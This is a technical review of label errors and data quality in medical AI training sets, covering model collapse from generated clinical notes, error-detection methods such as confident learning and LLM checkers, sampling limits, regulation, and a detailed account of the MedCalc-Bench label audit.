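Rare findings disappear partly by chance. If a finding occurs in one of every 1,000 reports, a set of 1,000 generated reports has a 37 percent chance of not including it, even if the model reproduces its frequency perfectly. The next model, trained on those reports, then has no example to learn from. The method of generating text speeds up the loss. GPT-2 chose each word only from the most likely options that together made up 95 percent of the probability. If "nodule" had a 1 percent chance at some point in a sentence and a more common word had the other 99 percent, GPT-2 would never write "nodule" there. Such settings are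 common because they make text more fluent, but less restrictive ones would probably have slowed the loss.

A larger and newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, declined in a different way when He et al. trained it on 1,000 notes about patients with glaucoma, an eye disease. The number of distinct words more than tripled over the generations because the notes filled up with irrelevant ones. A developer who counted only distinct words would have thought the data had improved, even though terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent.

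The researchers also trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. The X-rays stayed real, but the training reports became increasingly artificial. The share of reports that gave a false all-clear rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. The paper's figures for individual findings are less reliable. In one analysis, detection of a collapsed lung fell from 82 to 30 percent, but in another, the share of images reported as showing one rose from 34 to 95 percent.

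Two physicians then edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had produced each one. There were four summaries for each of 25 patients, one from each generation. The first generation in this test was trained on real summaries, but the physicians still changed 56.8 percent of its text. They changed 65.4 percent of the second generation's text and an average of 87.6 percent of the third and fourth generations'. The share of generated text they kept fell from 59.1 percent to less than 22 percent. The summaries clearly got worse, but they were poor even before the model was trained on generated text.

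### What slowed the collapse

He and colleagues tried three remedies on radiology reports, again with GPT-2: mixing in real reports, adding more generated ones, and filtering the data for quality. The filter kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones, along with the more unusual real reports.

| Training data for each generation | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 |
|---|---|
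| 75% real | 6.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 |
| All generated, always 5,000 reports | 212 |
| All generated, increasing to 25,000 reports | 347 |

The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4. Real data made a very large difference, most of which came from the first 25 percent.

Generating more reports did not help. He et al. conclude that it made the collapse worse, but the evidence for this is weak because the figure of 212 has a reported spread of plus or minus 209.

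Filtering hardly changed perplexity, but the filtered reports had 93 distinct words instead of 43 and kept more medical terms. Both counts are tiny, and 43 is lower than the 62 distinct words in the condition without any real reports. The benefit of mixing in real data therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

### Would hospital records collapse in the same way?

Hospitals keep their old notes when a model writes new ones. Human and AI-written text accumulate together, so a model trained on the whole record would still learn from the original notes. He et al. acknowledge that their experiment accelerated the process and that real contamination may be more gradual.

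Accumulating data across generations can reduce a model's error. Suppose a model estimates an average, such as patients' weight, from a set of real records and then generates an equally large set from its estimate. Each set adds a random error with variance v. If every generation learns only from the latest set, the errors add up, and the variance after four generations is 5v.

If all the sets stay in the pool, each new one has less influence. The first generated set makes up half the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so their errors count for a half, a third and a quarter. Variances shrink with the square of these shares, which gives a total after four generations of:

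v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25) ≈ 1.46v

The total never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow, so random errors stop building up. But the calculation does not cover systematic errors. If every model leaves out the same rare finding, the omission does not average out, and its effect grows with the share of AI-written text.

If hospitals added only AI-written text, in batches as large as the original record, the real share would fall to 20 percent after four generations. In the mixing experiment, perplexity rose from 5.4 to 8.2 when 25 percent of the reports were always real, and to 212 when none were. These results are only a rough guide to the combined effect in hospitals, because the researchers drew new real reports each time and discarded the older generated ones. Hospitals also continue to add notes written by people, which should keep the real share higher.

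AI-written notes in a hospital also describe actual patients, and clinicians are supposed to check them, but neither safeguard is complete. The X-ray model collapsed even though it had real images. In another test, GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from each patient's real diagnoses and drugs, and the number of useful instructions, such as when to take a drug or seek help, still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words.

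He and colleagues argue that busy clinicians will miss the errors because the text still reads fluently. Their evaluation does not show this, since the two physicians rewrote most of the bad summaries. The researchers also did not train a model on the edited versions, which would have been closer to what happens in a hospital.

The worst case therefore applies mainly to developers who train only on generated notes and repeat the process several times. It is a poor prediction of what will happen to a hospital's whole record. It applies even less to the rephrased MIMIC notes that PhysioNet released in October 2026, because those were generated directly from real notes that researchers can still use.

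A gradual loss of rare findings is more plausible. Suppose AI drafts half of a hospital's new notes and leaves out a small lung nodule in 40 percent of the drafts that should mention one. If nobody corrects the drafts, 20 percent of all the new notes that should mention a nodule will not. Collecting more notes would not fix this, and a developer could exclude the AI-written notes only if the hospital had marked them.

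## Methods for finding and correcting errors

A program can apply simple rules to a whole data set in minutes, while a clinician may need several minutes to review a single item. Developers therefore usually run the automated checks first and have clinicians review only what those checks cannot resolve.

| Method, cheapest first | What it needs | What it returns | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
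|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | The data and a list of rules | Rows or totals that break a rule | Impossible values, wrong units, duplicates | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Statistical detection | The labels and a model trained on them | Labels that conflict with the model's predictions | Scattered errors | Errors that follow a pattern |
| Model checks | Each example and its source | A verdict or a grade | Unsupported or contradictory statements | Errors in the source, and errors the checker shares |
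| Human checks | Clinicians, the source and a random sample | Corrected items and an estimated error rate | Most kinds, including subtle clinical ones | Anything outside the sample |

### Rule checks

A rule check is a condition that every row should meet. A program applies it to the whole table and lists the rows that fail. Rules for records like Mr Hart's might include these:

| Rule | Example of a failure | Possible cause |
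|---|---|---|
| Values are possible | Furosemide 8,000 mg by mouth | Typing error |
| Units are consistent | Weight rises from 80 to 176 kg overnight | Someone entered pounds |
| Dates are in order | Admission on 3 April, discharge on 8 March | Wrong month, or dates shifted separately |
| Rows are unique | The same tablet at the same minute, twice | A script copied the row |
| Fields agree | A man with a pregnancy code | Wrong sex or wrong code |

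None of these rules would flag Mr Hart's discharge dose of 40 mg, because that is an ordinary dose of furosemide. Comparing his note with the drug table, as EHRCon's annotators did, could reveal the conflict but not which dose is right.

Such rules are the same for every data set. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues, 2025) presents Medical Data Pecking, a method for creating rules that fit a particular group of patients, such as how many people with heart failure should also have kidney disease. A language model searches the medical literature for such figures and turns each one into a test that runs as code. A second model looks up the figures independently and corrects or discards the tests it cannot confirm. For heart failure patients in MIMIC-III, it corrected 55 percent of the original tests and discarded 10 percent.

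The tests exposed a source of labeling errors in MIMIC-III, which stores diagnosis codes without decimal points. For example, 428.0, a code for heart failure, appears as 4280. A program that searches for "428.0" finds no patients, and labels built on that search would mark every patient as free of the disease. Standard checks pass because the field contains text. The new tests failed because almost no patients were labeled with a diagnosis that many should have had.

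However, 90 to 97 percent of the 55 to 73 tests for each patient group failed, which makes a failure hard to use as a warning. One reviewer judged only 35 to 93 percent of the expected figures valid, depending on the group, and figures on drug use were the worst. Even tests with correct figures mostly failed, partly because patients in intensive care are much sicker than the general population described in the literature. Girshovitz and colleagues accept that a failed test does not prove the data are bad. A result of exactly zero is probably the most useful warning, since it tends to come from a formatting fault, a badly defined patient group or a mismatch in how the data set codes its drugs.

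Tests of totals also miss errors that cancel out, as most of the wrong diabetes labels in the Dublin maternity records did.

### Labels that conflict with a model's predictions

Confident learning looks for wrong labels without any outside reference. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with the existing labels and a model's estimate of how probable each possible label is. The estimate has to come from a model that did not train on the example in question, because such a model could have memorised a wrong label. Developers therefore split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every example has a prediction. The method then has four steps:

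1. Set a threshold for each category: the average probability the model gives that category among the examples that carry its label.
2. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
3. Flag the example if this category differs from its label.
4. Count the flags for each pair of categories, and scale the counts to the number of labels in the data set to estimate how common each kind of error is.

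The six invented notes below are labeled "yes" or "no" for heart failure. The threshold for "yes" is the average of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05, which is 0.40. The threshold for "no" is the average of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.72, which is 0.75.

| Note | Label | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Category that reaches its threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | No flag |
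| B | Yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes | No flag |
| C | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | No | Suspected error |
| D | No | 0.02 | 0.98 | No | No flag |
| E | No | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes | Suspected error |
| F | No | 0.28 | 0.72 | Neither | Not counted |

Notes B and E have the same probabilities. This model rarely gives heart failure a high probability, so 0.45 is high for that category and counts as a "yes". A simpler method that flagged every label with the lower probability would have flagged B and missed E. The separate thresholds are useful in medicine, where models often give rare diagnoses low probabilities.

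Among the notes labelled "yes", the method counts two correct labels and one error. Among the three labelled "no", it counts one of each, then scales both counts to 1.5 so that they add up to three. The estimated total is 2.5 errors in six labels, though six notes are far too few for a real estimate. Northcutt and colleagues then remove the suspected errors, retrain the model and give the remaining examples more weight to compensate. Here, an estimated 3.5 notes are true cases but only two have the right label, so each remaining "yes" would count 1.75 times.

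The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. Systematic errors break this assumption. For example, of the 100 patients whose dose changed, 60 have the old dose as their label. A model that cannot tell these patients apart will give the old dose a probability of 0.6 and the current dose 0.4 for all of them. The thresholds are averages of these probabilities, so they are also 0.6 and 0.4. Both doses therefore reach their threshold for every patient, and the method chooses the more probable one, the old dose. It then flags the 40 correct labels and none of the 60 wrong ones.

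Even without such an extreme pattern, confident learning can miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a review of the labels on 40,000 scanned documents. The review found 11.8 percent of the labels wrong or doubtful, while confident learning put the rate at 2.0 to 6.0 percent, depending on the model. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. The documents were not medical records, but *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in medical images, where the method gave few false alarms but missed many errors.

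Chaudhry and colleagues find mislabelled images by using a model's internal representation of each image instead of its final prediction, because the last layer of a neural network is the most likely to have memorised wrong labels. They describe each category by the typical range of its images, ignoring outliers, and flag an image that fits the other category much better than its own. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced the model's test errors by 33.8 percent.

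*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a faster method that needs only the final trained model. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed four extra models and about 23 minutes of computing. When errors were more common in one direction than the other, the new method separated right from wrong labels better than confident learning in every run. This test also used everyday images. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that the results of confident learning vary widely between data sets and kinds of error. A developer should therefore add some known errors to the data and count how many the method finds.

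Clinical researchers use these methods mostly where a person can check the result quickly. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes web tools that flag X-rays whose label for the body part, projection or rotation conflicts with a model's prediction. Anyone can see that an image labelled "knee" shows a hand, but deciding whether a flagged diagnosis is wrong takes far more work.

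### Filters for generated text

Developers of generated training sets often have a language model check each example against its source. A program then keeps or removes the example based on the model's verdict.

| Data set | Writer | Checker | Removed | What people found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallTune | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.3% of the pairs | People checked only the test set |
| MedHal | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7–18% of the statements, depending on the source | 8.7% of 400 labels judged invalid |
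| VietMed-MCQ | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | 7.8% of the questions | 1.6% of 500 questions had possibly serious faults |
| MedNotes | GPT-4.1 | Several evaluator programs | 8.6% of the patient visits | One physician looked informally at a few notes |

*MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write more than a million questions and answers about medical images. GPT-4o then checked them against the published captions and context, without the images. This check can catch an invented tumour that the caption contradicts. But it cannot confirm a detail that is visible in the image and absent from the caption, so it may remove correct answers or let wrong ones through.

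For *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 helped turn existing medical data into true and false statements. The researchers then had the model classify each statement and kept only those where its answer matched the label. Some of the false statements were made by swapping details, such as drugs, between patients' notes. If both patients take furosemide, the swapped statement is true but labelled "false", and the filter should remove it.

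Two doctoral students in medical fields checked 100 statements for each of four tasks. They judged all the labels for summaries valid, but only 84 percent of those for general medical knowledge. If each task's rate held across the full set of 828,974 statements, about 75,000 labels would be invalid. Some of the invalid statements were true at one point in a patient's illness but false at the time the statement implied.

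In *VietMed-MCQ*, Huynh, Dao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check for questions on Vietnamese traditional medicine. One model supplied an answer to each question and a supporting quotation from the source passage. A second model, from a different company, read the passage and answered the question without seeing the first model's answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the quotation appeared word for word in the source. They acknowledge that a quotation can appear in the source without supporting the answer. For example, "40 mg once a day" appears word for word in Mr Hart's note, but that does not show that an answer quoting it is correct.

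The two checks also did not cover the order of the answers. Option B was correct in 50.3 percent of the 3,190 remaining questions, so a model trained on them could learn to favour B. The researchers shuffled the options when they tested models, and anyone training on the questions should do the same.

A filter can also send faulty text back for revision. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, generated notes for 1,485 patient visits from codes, drugs and laboratory values. Their system, MedNotes, accepted a note only if it met four conditions:

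- factual accuracy of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1
- at least 90 percent of the important items in the record
- a score of at least 0.67 for consistency between its sections
- no critical unsupported statements

At first, 69.4 percent of the notes passed, and after up to two revisions, 91.4 percent did. The process cost an average of about 10 cents and took about 77 seconds per visit. GPT-4.1 revised the notes using the evaluators' feedback, so some may have passed without becoming more accurate. An independent review could compare the quality of notes that passed at first with that of notes that passed after revision, but Fatehi and colleagues had only one physician's informal opinion.

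### MedVAL: twelve physicians and ten models

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia et al., 2025) measured how well language models check medical text and used a method called MedVAL to train some of them to do it better. Twelve physicians graded 840 texts that language models had written for six tasks, including answering questions about drugs, summarising radiology reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish. The models had been told to include errors of a given severity in about three quarters of the texts. The physicians did not know this and graded each text from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). Grades 1 and 2 counted as safe, and grades 3 and 4 as unsafe.

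Ten models graded the same texts, and the researchers trained five of them. No physician labelled the training data. GPT-4o produced a clean and a deliberately damaged version of 2,000 texts and then graded both. The researchers kept an example if GPT-4o's grades were close enough to the intended damage, using this score:

1 − [a² + (b − d)² + (b − a − d)²] / 6

Here d is the intended damage, from 0 to 1, and a and b are the damage that GPT-4o found in the clean and the damaged version. Of the 2,000 examples, 1,131 passed by scoring at least 0.9. This threshold is lenient. If the intended damage was 0.33, the level for minor errors, and GPT-4o found no damage in either version, the score is still 0.96. The trained model would learn to overlook the same error.

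The results for telling safe from unsafe texts were:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Unsafe texts caught before | Unsafe texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 76.0% | 8.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 78.7% | 67.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.2% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.3% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
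| Average | 70.8% | 80.6% | 64.7% | 83.7% |

The paper's average gains cover only the five models that the researchers trained, although its abstract presents them as covering ten. More than half of the gain in accuracy comes from the smallest model, which at first classified almost everything as safe. Average accuracy across the other four models rose from 76.6 to 81.8 percent.

GPT-4o did not get better at deciding whether a text was safe or unsafe, and after training it missed about one unsafe text in five, up from one in six. But its F1 on the harder task of choosing among the four grades rose from 54.5 to 58.7 percent, and the average for the five models on that task rose from 36.7 to 51.0 percent. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher before training.

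Physicians agreed well on the 90 texts that more than one of them graded (Krippendorff's alpha 0.85). On those texts, GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five percentage points. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only 90 texts, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

A checker's usefulness as a filter also depends on how common errors are. More than half of the MedVAL texts were unsafe. In a training set of 1,000 pairs with only 50 unsafe ones, the trained GPT-4o would catch about 40 of them and leave 10. It also wrongly rejected 9.4 percent of the safe texts in the test, and at that rate it would reject about 89 of the 950 safe pairs. The share of unsafe pairs would fall from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, but more than two thirds of the rejected pairs would be safe.

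### When the checker shares the writer's errors

A model that gets a fact wrong when it writes an answer will probably get it wrong again when it checks the answer. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same text.

If 100 of 1,000 generated pairs are wrong, a checker that misses one error in five, whatever the cause, leaves 20 wrong pairs. If the checker is also prone to the mistake behind 50 of the errors, it accepts all 50 and misses 10 of the other 50, leaving 60. The developer sees only that the checker removed 40 pairs and could easily conclude that the data had fewer errors to begin with.

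The same reasoning applies to agreement between any two labellers. If each gets 15 percent of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of the other, both are right 72.25 percent of the time and both are wrong 2.25 percent of the time, so about 3 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* found the same 3 percent in a simulation on breast cancer data with error rates of 15 percent. But if both labellers make the same mistake, such as always copying the first dose in a note, they will agree on the wrong dose for every patient whose dose changed.

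Filtering generated text with the model that wrote it can still help. In MedVAL, GPT-4o both wrote and filtered the examples. The smallest Llama model reached an F1 of 33.4 percent after training on all the examples and 42.9 percent after training on the filtered ones. The gain for Qwen3 was smaller, from 51.1 to 52.7 percent. Such a filter can catch slips and failures to follow instructions, even if it cannot catch errors that the model repeats when it checks its own text.

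The best protection against label errors is information that the generating model did not have. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinical NLP Performance through Language Model-Generated Synthetic Clinical Data*, trained a separate model on expert-labelled examples and used it to correct the labels of generated ones. Models trained only on generated data did much worse than models trained on real data before this correction, but came close after it. In a test on inflammation of the oesophagus in cancer patients, the corrector learned from 200 expert-labelled notes. A model trained only on generated notes labelled by this corrector did about as well as one trained on 1,243 expert-labelled notes. The generating models were early ones, but a corrector trained on expert labels should still add information that a generating model cannot get by rereading its own output.

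Some answers can also be worked out again from scratch. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this for a set of medical calculations and found that at least 27.3 percent of 1,047 test labels were probably wrong. The next section describes this audit in detail.

### What a sample can prove

Clinicians can rarely check a whole training set, so they check a sample and use it to estimate the error rate of the rest. A computer should choose the sample at random after all filtering is done, because the first 100 rows may all come from one ward or one template. Reviewers need the original source and should write down their own answer before they see the label. Ideally, two people review each item so that the team can measure agreement.

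A random sample without any errors does not prove that the whole set is free of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all correct is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, statisticians use the rule of three to set an approximate 95 percent upper confidence limit of 3/n on the true error rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of such samples would contain no errors.

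| Pairs checked, no errors found | Upper limit, rule of three | Exact upper limit | Wrong pairs still possible in a set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | About 300 |

Checking ten times as many pairs therefore lowers the limit to a tenth of its value. A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7 percent for 100 pairs and 0.47 percent for 1,000.

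The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80 percent of errors and find none in a sample of 100, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 / (0.8 × 100), or 3.75 percent.

The limit also applies only to the set as a whole. If 1 percent of the pairs are about a rare disease, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that disease is 26 percent. Developers should therefore draw separate samples from the groups where they expect errors, such as pairs about patients whose dose changed, and weight the results by group size to get an overall rate.

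Evaluating a filter requires a sample of accepted items, to see how many errors remain, and a sample of rejected items, to see how many good examples the filter removed. The human reviews of MedHal and VietMed-MCQ covered only accepted items, so they do not show how much the filters improved the data or how many good examples were lost.

To reduce the human work, a model can judge every example, or a larger sample, while people check some of its judgments. *InfiMed-Foundation* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to score 500 samples from each of several medical data sets, and dropped some sets entirely. Scoring samples can expose a bad source, but dropping a whole set also discards its good examples.

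Checking the judge also makes it possible to correct its figures. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o accepted 63.8 percent of a medical model's answers to 962 questions about discharge summaries. Three medical students checked 100 of the verdicts, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority vote on 94. According to the students, it had accepted 83 of 87 right answers (95.4 percent) and 2 of 13 wrong ones (15.4 percent). The corrected share of right answers is:

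(measured share − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For these figures, the corrected share is (0.638 − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154), or about 60.5 percent. But the 0.154 rate is based on only 13 answers. If GPT-4o had accepted four of them instead of two, the corrected share would be 51 percent. The paper also reports that GPT-4o had accepted 63 percent of the sampled answers, while its table of results shows 85 percent, so the error rates are doubtful. To correct a judge's figures reliably, reviewers need to check a good number of wrong answers as well as right ones.

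### Deleting, correcting or down-weighting suspect items

Deleting suspect items is easy, but it also removes good examples, especially of rare cases, because they look unusual. For example, a set of 10,000 records might include 100 that describe a rare disease, and a filter might flag 40 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. Deleting every flagged record would remove 139 records, or 1.4 percent of the set, but 40 percent of the examples of the disease.

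Even a sensible filtering rule can make some kinds of patients rare or absent in the training data. The MIMIC team hid the exact ages of patients over 89 by shifting their birth dates, so these patients appear to be about 300 years old in MIMIC-III. A rule that deletes everyone over 120 would remove all of them. Similarly, MedNotes rejected visits whose records were too sparse or ambiguous, so a model trained on its notes would learn less about patients with sparse records.

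Repeating the detection and having people review the results reduces the risk of wrong corrections. *Machine learning detection of small Strombolian eruptions in noisy multitemporal infrared images* is about a volcano, but its procedure would work equally well for medical records. The researchers ran confident learning five times and reviewed the images flagged in all five runs, then those flagged in four, then those flagged in three. They moved 1,288 of 54,071 images to a different category and looked at each image before changing its label.

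Correcting an example keeps it in the training set and can teach a model more than deleting it, as in Epifano's experiment with bad medical advice. But correction needs a source more reliable than the original label. *CanID*, a study of childhood tumours, describes automatic correction as less appropriate unless a pathologist reviews the suspected cases, so the researchers instead tested how well their model tolerated wrong labels.

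Automatically reversing every flagged yes-or-no label improves the data only if more than half of the flags are right. If 100 flags include 40 real errors, reversing all 100 labels corrects 40 and makes 60 wrong. The scanned-document review also tried flagging every page whose label differed from the model's prediction, but only 38 to 53 percent of those flags were right, so replacing the labels automatically would have helped little or made the data worse. Automatic replacement makes more sense for the chest CT labels, where radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in most disputes.

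Down-weighting keeps a suspect example but reduces its influence on training. With a weight of 0.5, an example changes the model half as much as a normal one. The 40 flagged cases of the rare disease would count as 20 instead of being removed, but any wrong labels among the flagged records would also keep half their influence. Northcutt and colleagues prefer removal because weights based on imperfect predictions can pass the first model's errors on to the next one. That objection is fair for a common category with plenty of clean examples, but for a rare disease, losing 40 percent of the cases is probably worse.

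A reasonable policy is to correct items that reviewers can check against the source, delete items that have no valid answer (such as a question about a result that isn't in the note), and down-weight items that remain uncertain. Developers should keep the original label and record the reason for each change so that they can undo a bad rule. They should also compare how many items each disease and patient group lost.

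### Legal and reporting requirements

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Developers must also have suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and must look for gaps and biases. The article sets no maximum error rate, so developers would have to justify the rate they accept.

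These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

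The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance in December 2024 on planned changes to AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they will collect, label and manage the data for each update, and how they will establish the reference labels. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can use another approach if it complies with the law.

Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting checklist for studies of language models in healthcare, researchers should describe where their data came from and how they prepared them. If people labelled the data, researchers should also report the instructions, the number and background of the annotators, and how well the annotators agreed. Girshovitz and colleagues suggest that automated tests could implement recommendations such as STANDING Together, a set intended to reduce bias in medical AI. Reporting checklists make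 bad data easier to recognise but do not forbid their use, so researchers whose annotators barely agreed could still follow TRIPOD-LLM fully if they reported the low agreement.

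## The audit of the MedCalc-Bench labels, step by step

MedCalc-Bench is a set of 11,100 questions that ask a language model to work out a medical score or value from a patient's note. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and several medical schools published it in 2024, and developers have since used it to test and train models. A team at Stanford later used a language model to check and recompute the labels, then had physicians judge some of the disputed ones.

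### Where the labels came from

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website where doctors look up medical formulas. Some calculators apply an equation, and others add up points for findings such as age or blood pressure. Most of the patient notes came from a public collection that consists mainly of case reports from medical journals. Clinicians wrote some of the others, and the rest were generated from templates. The dataset has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions.

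The labels for the collected notes took four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 looked for 32 common items, such as weight and sodium, in each note. The researchers shortlisted a note for a calculator if it contained at least one item the calculator needs.
2. GPT-3.5 judged whether the calculator suited the patient. If it could not tell, its instructions were to make its best inference.
3. GPT-4 extracted the remaining items. The researchers kept a note if it had every number the calculator needs and at least half of all its items.
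4. A script for each calculator turned the extracted values into a score, which became the label.

The researchers also checked the extracted values in the test set by hand, but they missed many errors. Even the example they published for the first step contains two errors. GPT-3.5 recorded a systolic blood pressure of 110 for a patient whose note gives only a heart rate of 110. It also recorded his bilirubin, a substance measured in blood, as "0.34 centimeters", which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall.

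Doctors write case reports for other doctors to read, so unlike raw hospital records, these reports have no blanks from de-identification and no drug table that contradicts the text. The audit is still relevant because many hospital data sets get their labels in the same way, with a model that extracts values and a script that processes them. Hospital notes are messier, so they would probably lead to more extraction errors.

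### Three wrong labels

The Stanford audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, describes three types of error and gives an example of each.

**A wrong value.** A 58-year-old man with diabetes had dangerously acidic blood. The question asked for his anion gap, which rises when acids build up, corrected for the blood protein albumin. His note has no albumin value. GPT-4 apparently took his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, which is normally about 4. With that value, the standard formula gives the published label:

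(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

The first part, sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, comes to 30. This very high gap fits the patient's condition, but the false albumin value made the result negative. An albumin of 17.1 is physically impossible, so a simple rule check would have caught it.

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. A script counted one value twice, which made the score in the label too high.

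**A question that does not fit the patient.** High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, so doctors use a formula to estimate the sodium level without this effect. The data set applied the formula to a 55-year-old woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL:

141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392

The arithmetic is right, but there was no dilution to correct for. Such questions may have got into the set because GPT-3.5 was instructed to guess when in doubt.

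Ye and colleagues argue that the correct label for both patients is "unknown". They would keep such questions and give credit for abstaining, because a model used in a hospital should also recognise when it cannot calculate a score. Deleting the questions would remove the wrong labels but would not teach a model when to abstain. A model trained on these questions may learn to abstain too readily, so in their training experiment they instructed it to use "unknown" sparingly.

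### Phase 1: checking the old labels

The first phase was a simple check of whether the labels needed more work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each note and question from the test set, the old label, the values GPT-4 had extracted, and an explanation of the calculation. It could search the web for the scoring rules and was instructed to flag only errors that mattered clinically.

Gemini checked each label five times, and a label counted as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. Requiring four flags is very effective against random errors. If each run independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a correct label, at least four runs would flag the same correct label only about once in 2,200 cases. But an error in how Gemini interprets a scoring rule may recur in all five runs.

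The audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6 percent), across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician then reviewed seven flagged cases from his own field and agreed with Gemini on all seven. Seven cases are weak evidence, since a true agreement rate of 65 percent would produce seven agreements out of seven about 5 percent of the time. The physician also chose the cases himself and read Gemini's criticism of each label before judging it.

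### Phase 2: recomputing every label

Gemini then recalculated each answer from the note and question alone, without seeing the old label, so it couldn't just accept a plausible number. It could search for formulas and run code, and was instructed to answer "unknown" if the note lacked essential information.

A new label again needed four matching answers out of five. The researchers also accepted three if one of the other two was within 5 percent of them for a number, or within one day for a date. They set the remaining cases aside.

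| Result of recomputation | Test questions |
|---|---|
| New label within 5 percent of the old one | 601 |
| New label differs by more than 5 percent | 220 |
| New label is "unknown" | 66 |
| No new label, because the five answers varied too much | 160 |
| All | 1,047 |

The 220 and the 66 add up to 286 likely errors, or 27.3 percent of the test set. This percentage is based on counting all 160 undecided cases as correct, although they are probably harder than average. Among the 887 questions with a new label, 32 percent had an old label that conflicted with it.

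Ye and colleagues take some reassurance from the similar totals of 279 and 286, but the two phases could have flagged different cases. The paper does not report how many cases they had in common, and two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 76 by chance. Since Gemini did the work in both phases, the totals would also be similar if it had misread the same rules twice.

### Phase 3: physicians on 50 disputed cases

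Three physicians who co-wrote the audit calculated answers for 50 of the 286 flagged questions. The researchers chose these questions from a list ranked by how much the old and new labels differed, with "unknown" counting as the largest possible difference. One physician handled each question, without seeing either label.

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the physician | 10 of 50 (20%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
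| 95 percent confidence interval | 11–33% | 60–84% |
| Average relative error | 72.7% | 20.1% |

The relative error is the difference between two values divided by their average. For example, if a label is 16 and the physician's answer is 12, the relative error is 4/14, or about 29 percent.

The new labels were clearly better on these cases. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because it does not depend on Gemini's judgment. As in the de-identification study at Texas Children's Hospital, a model found real errors in a reference that people had already checked.

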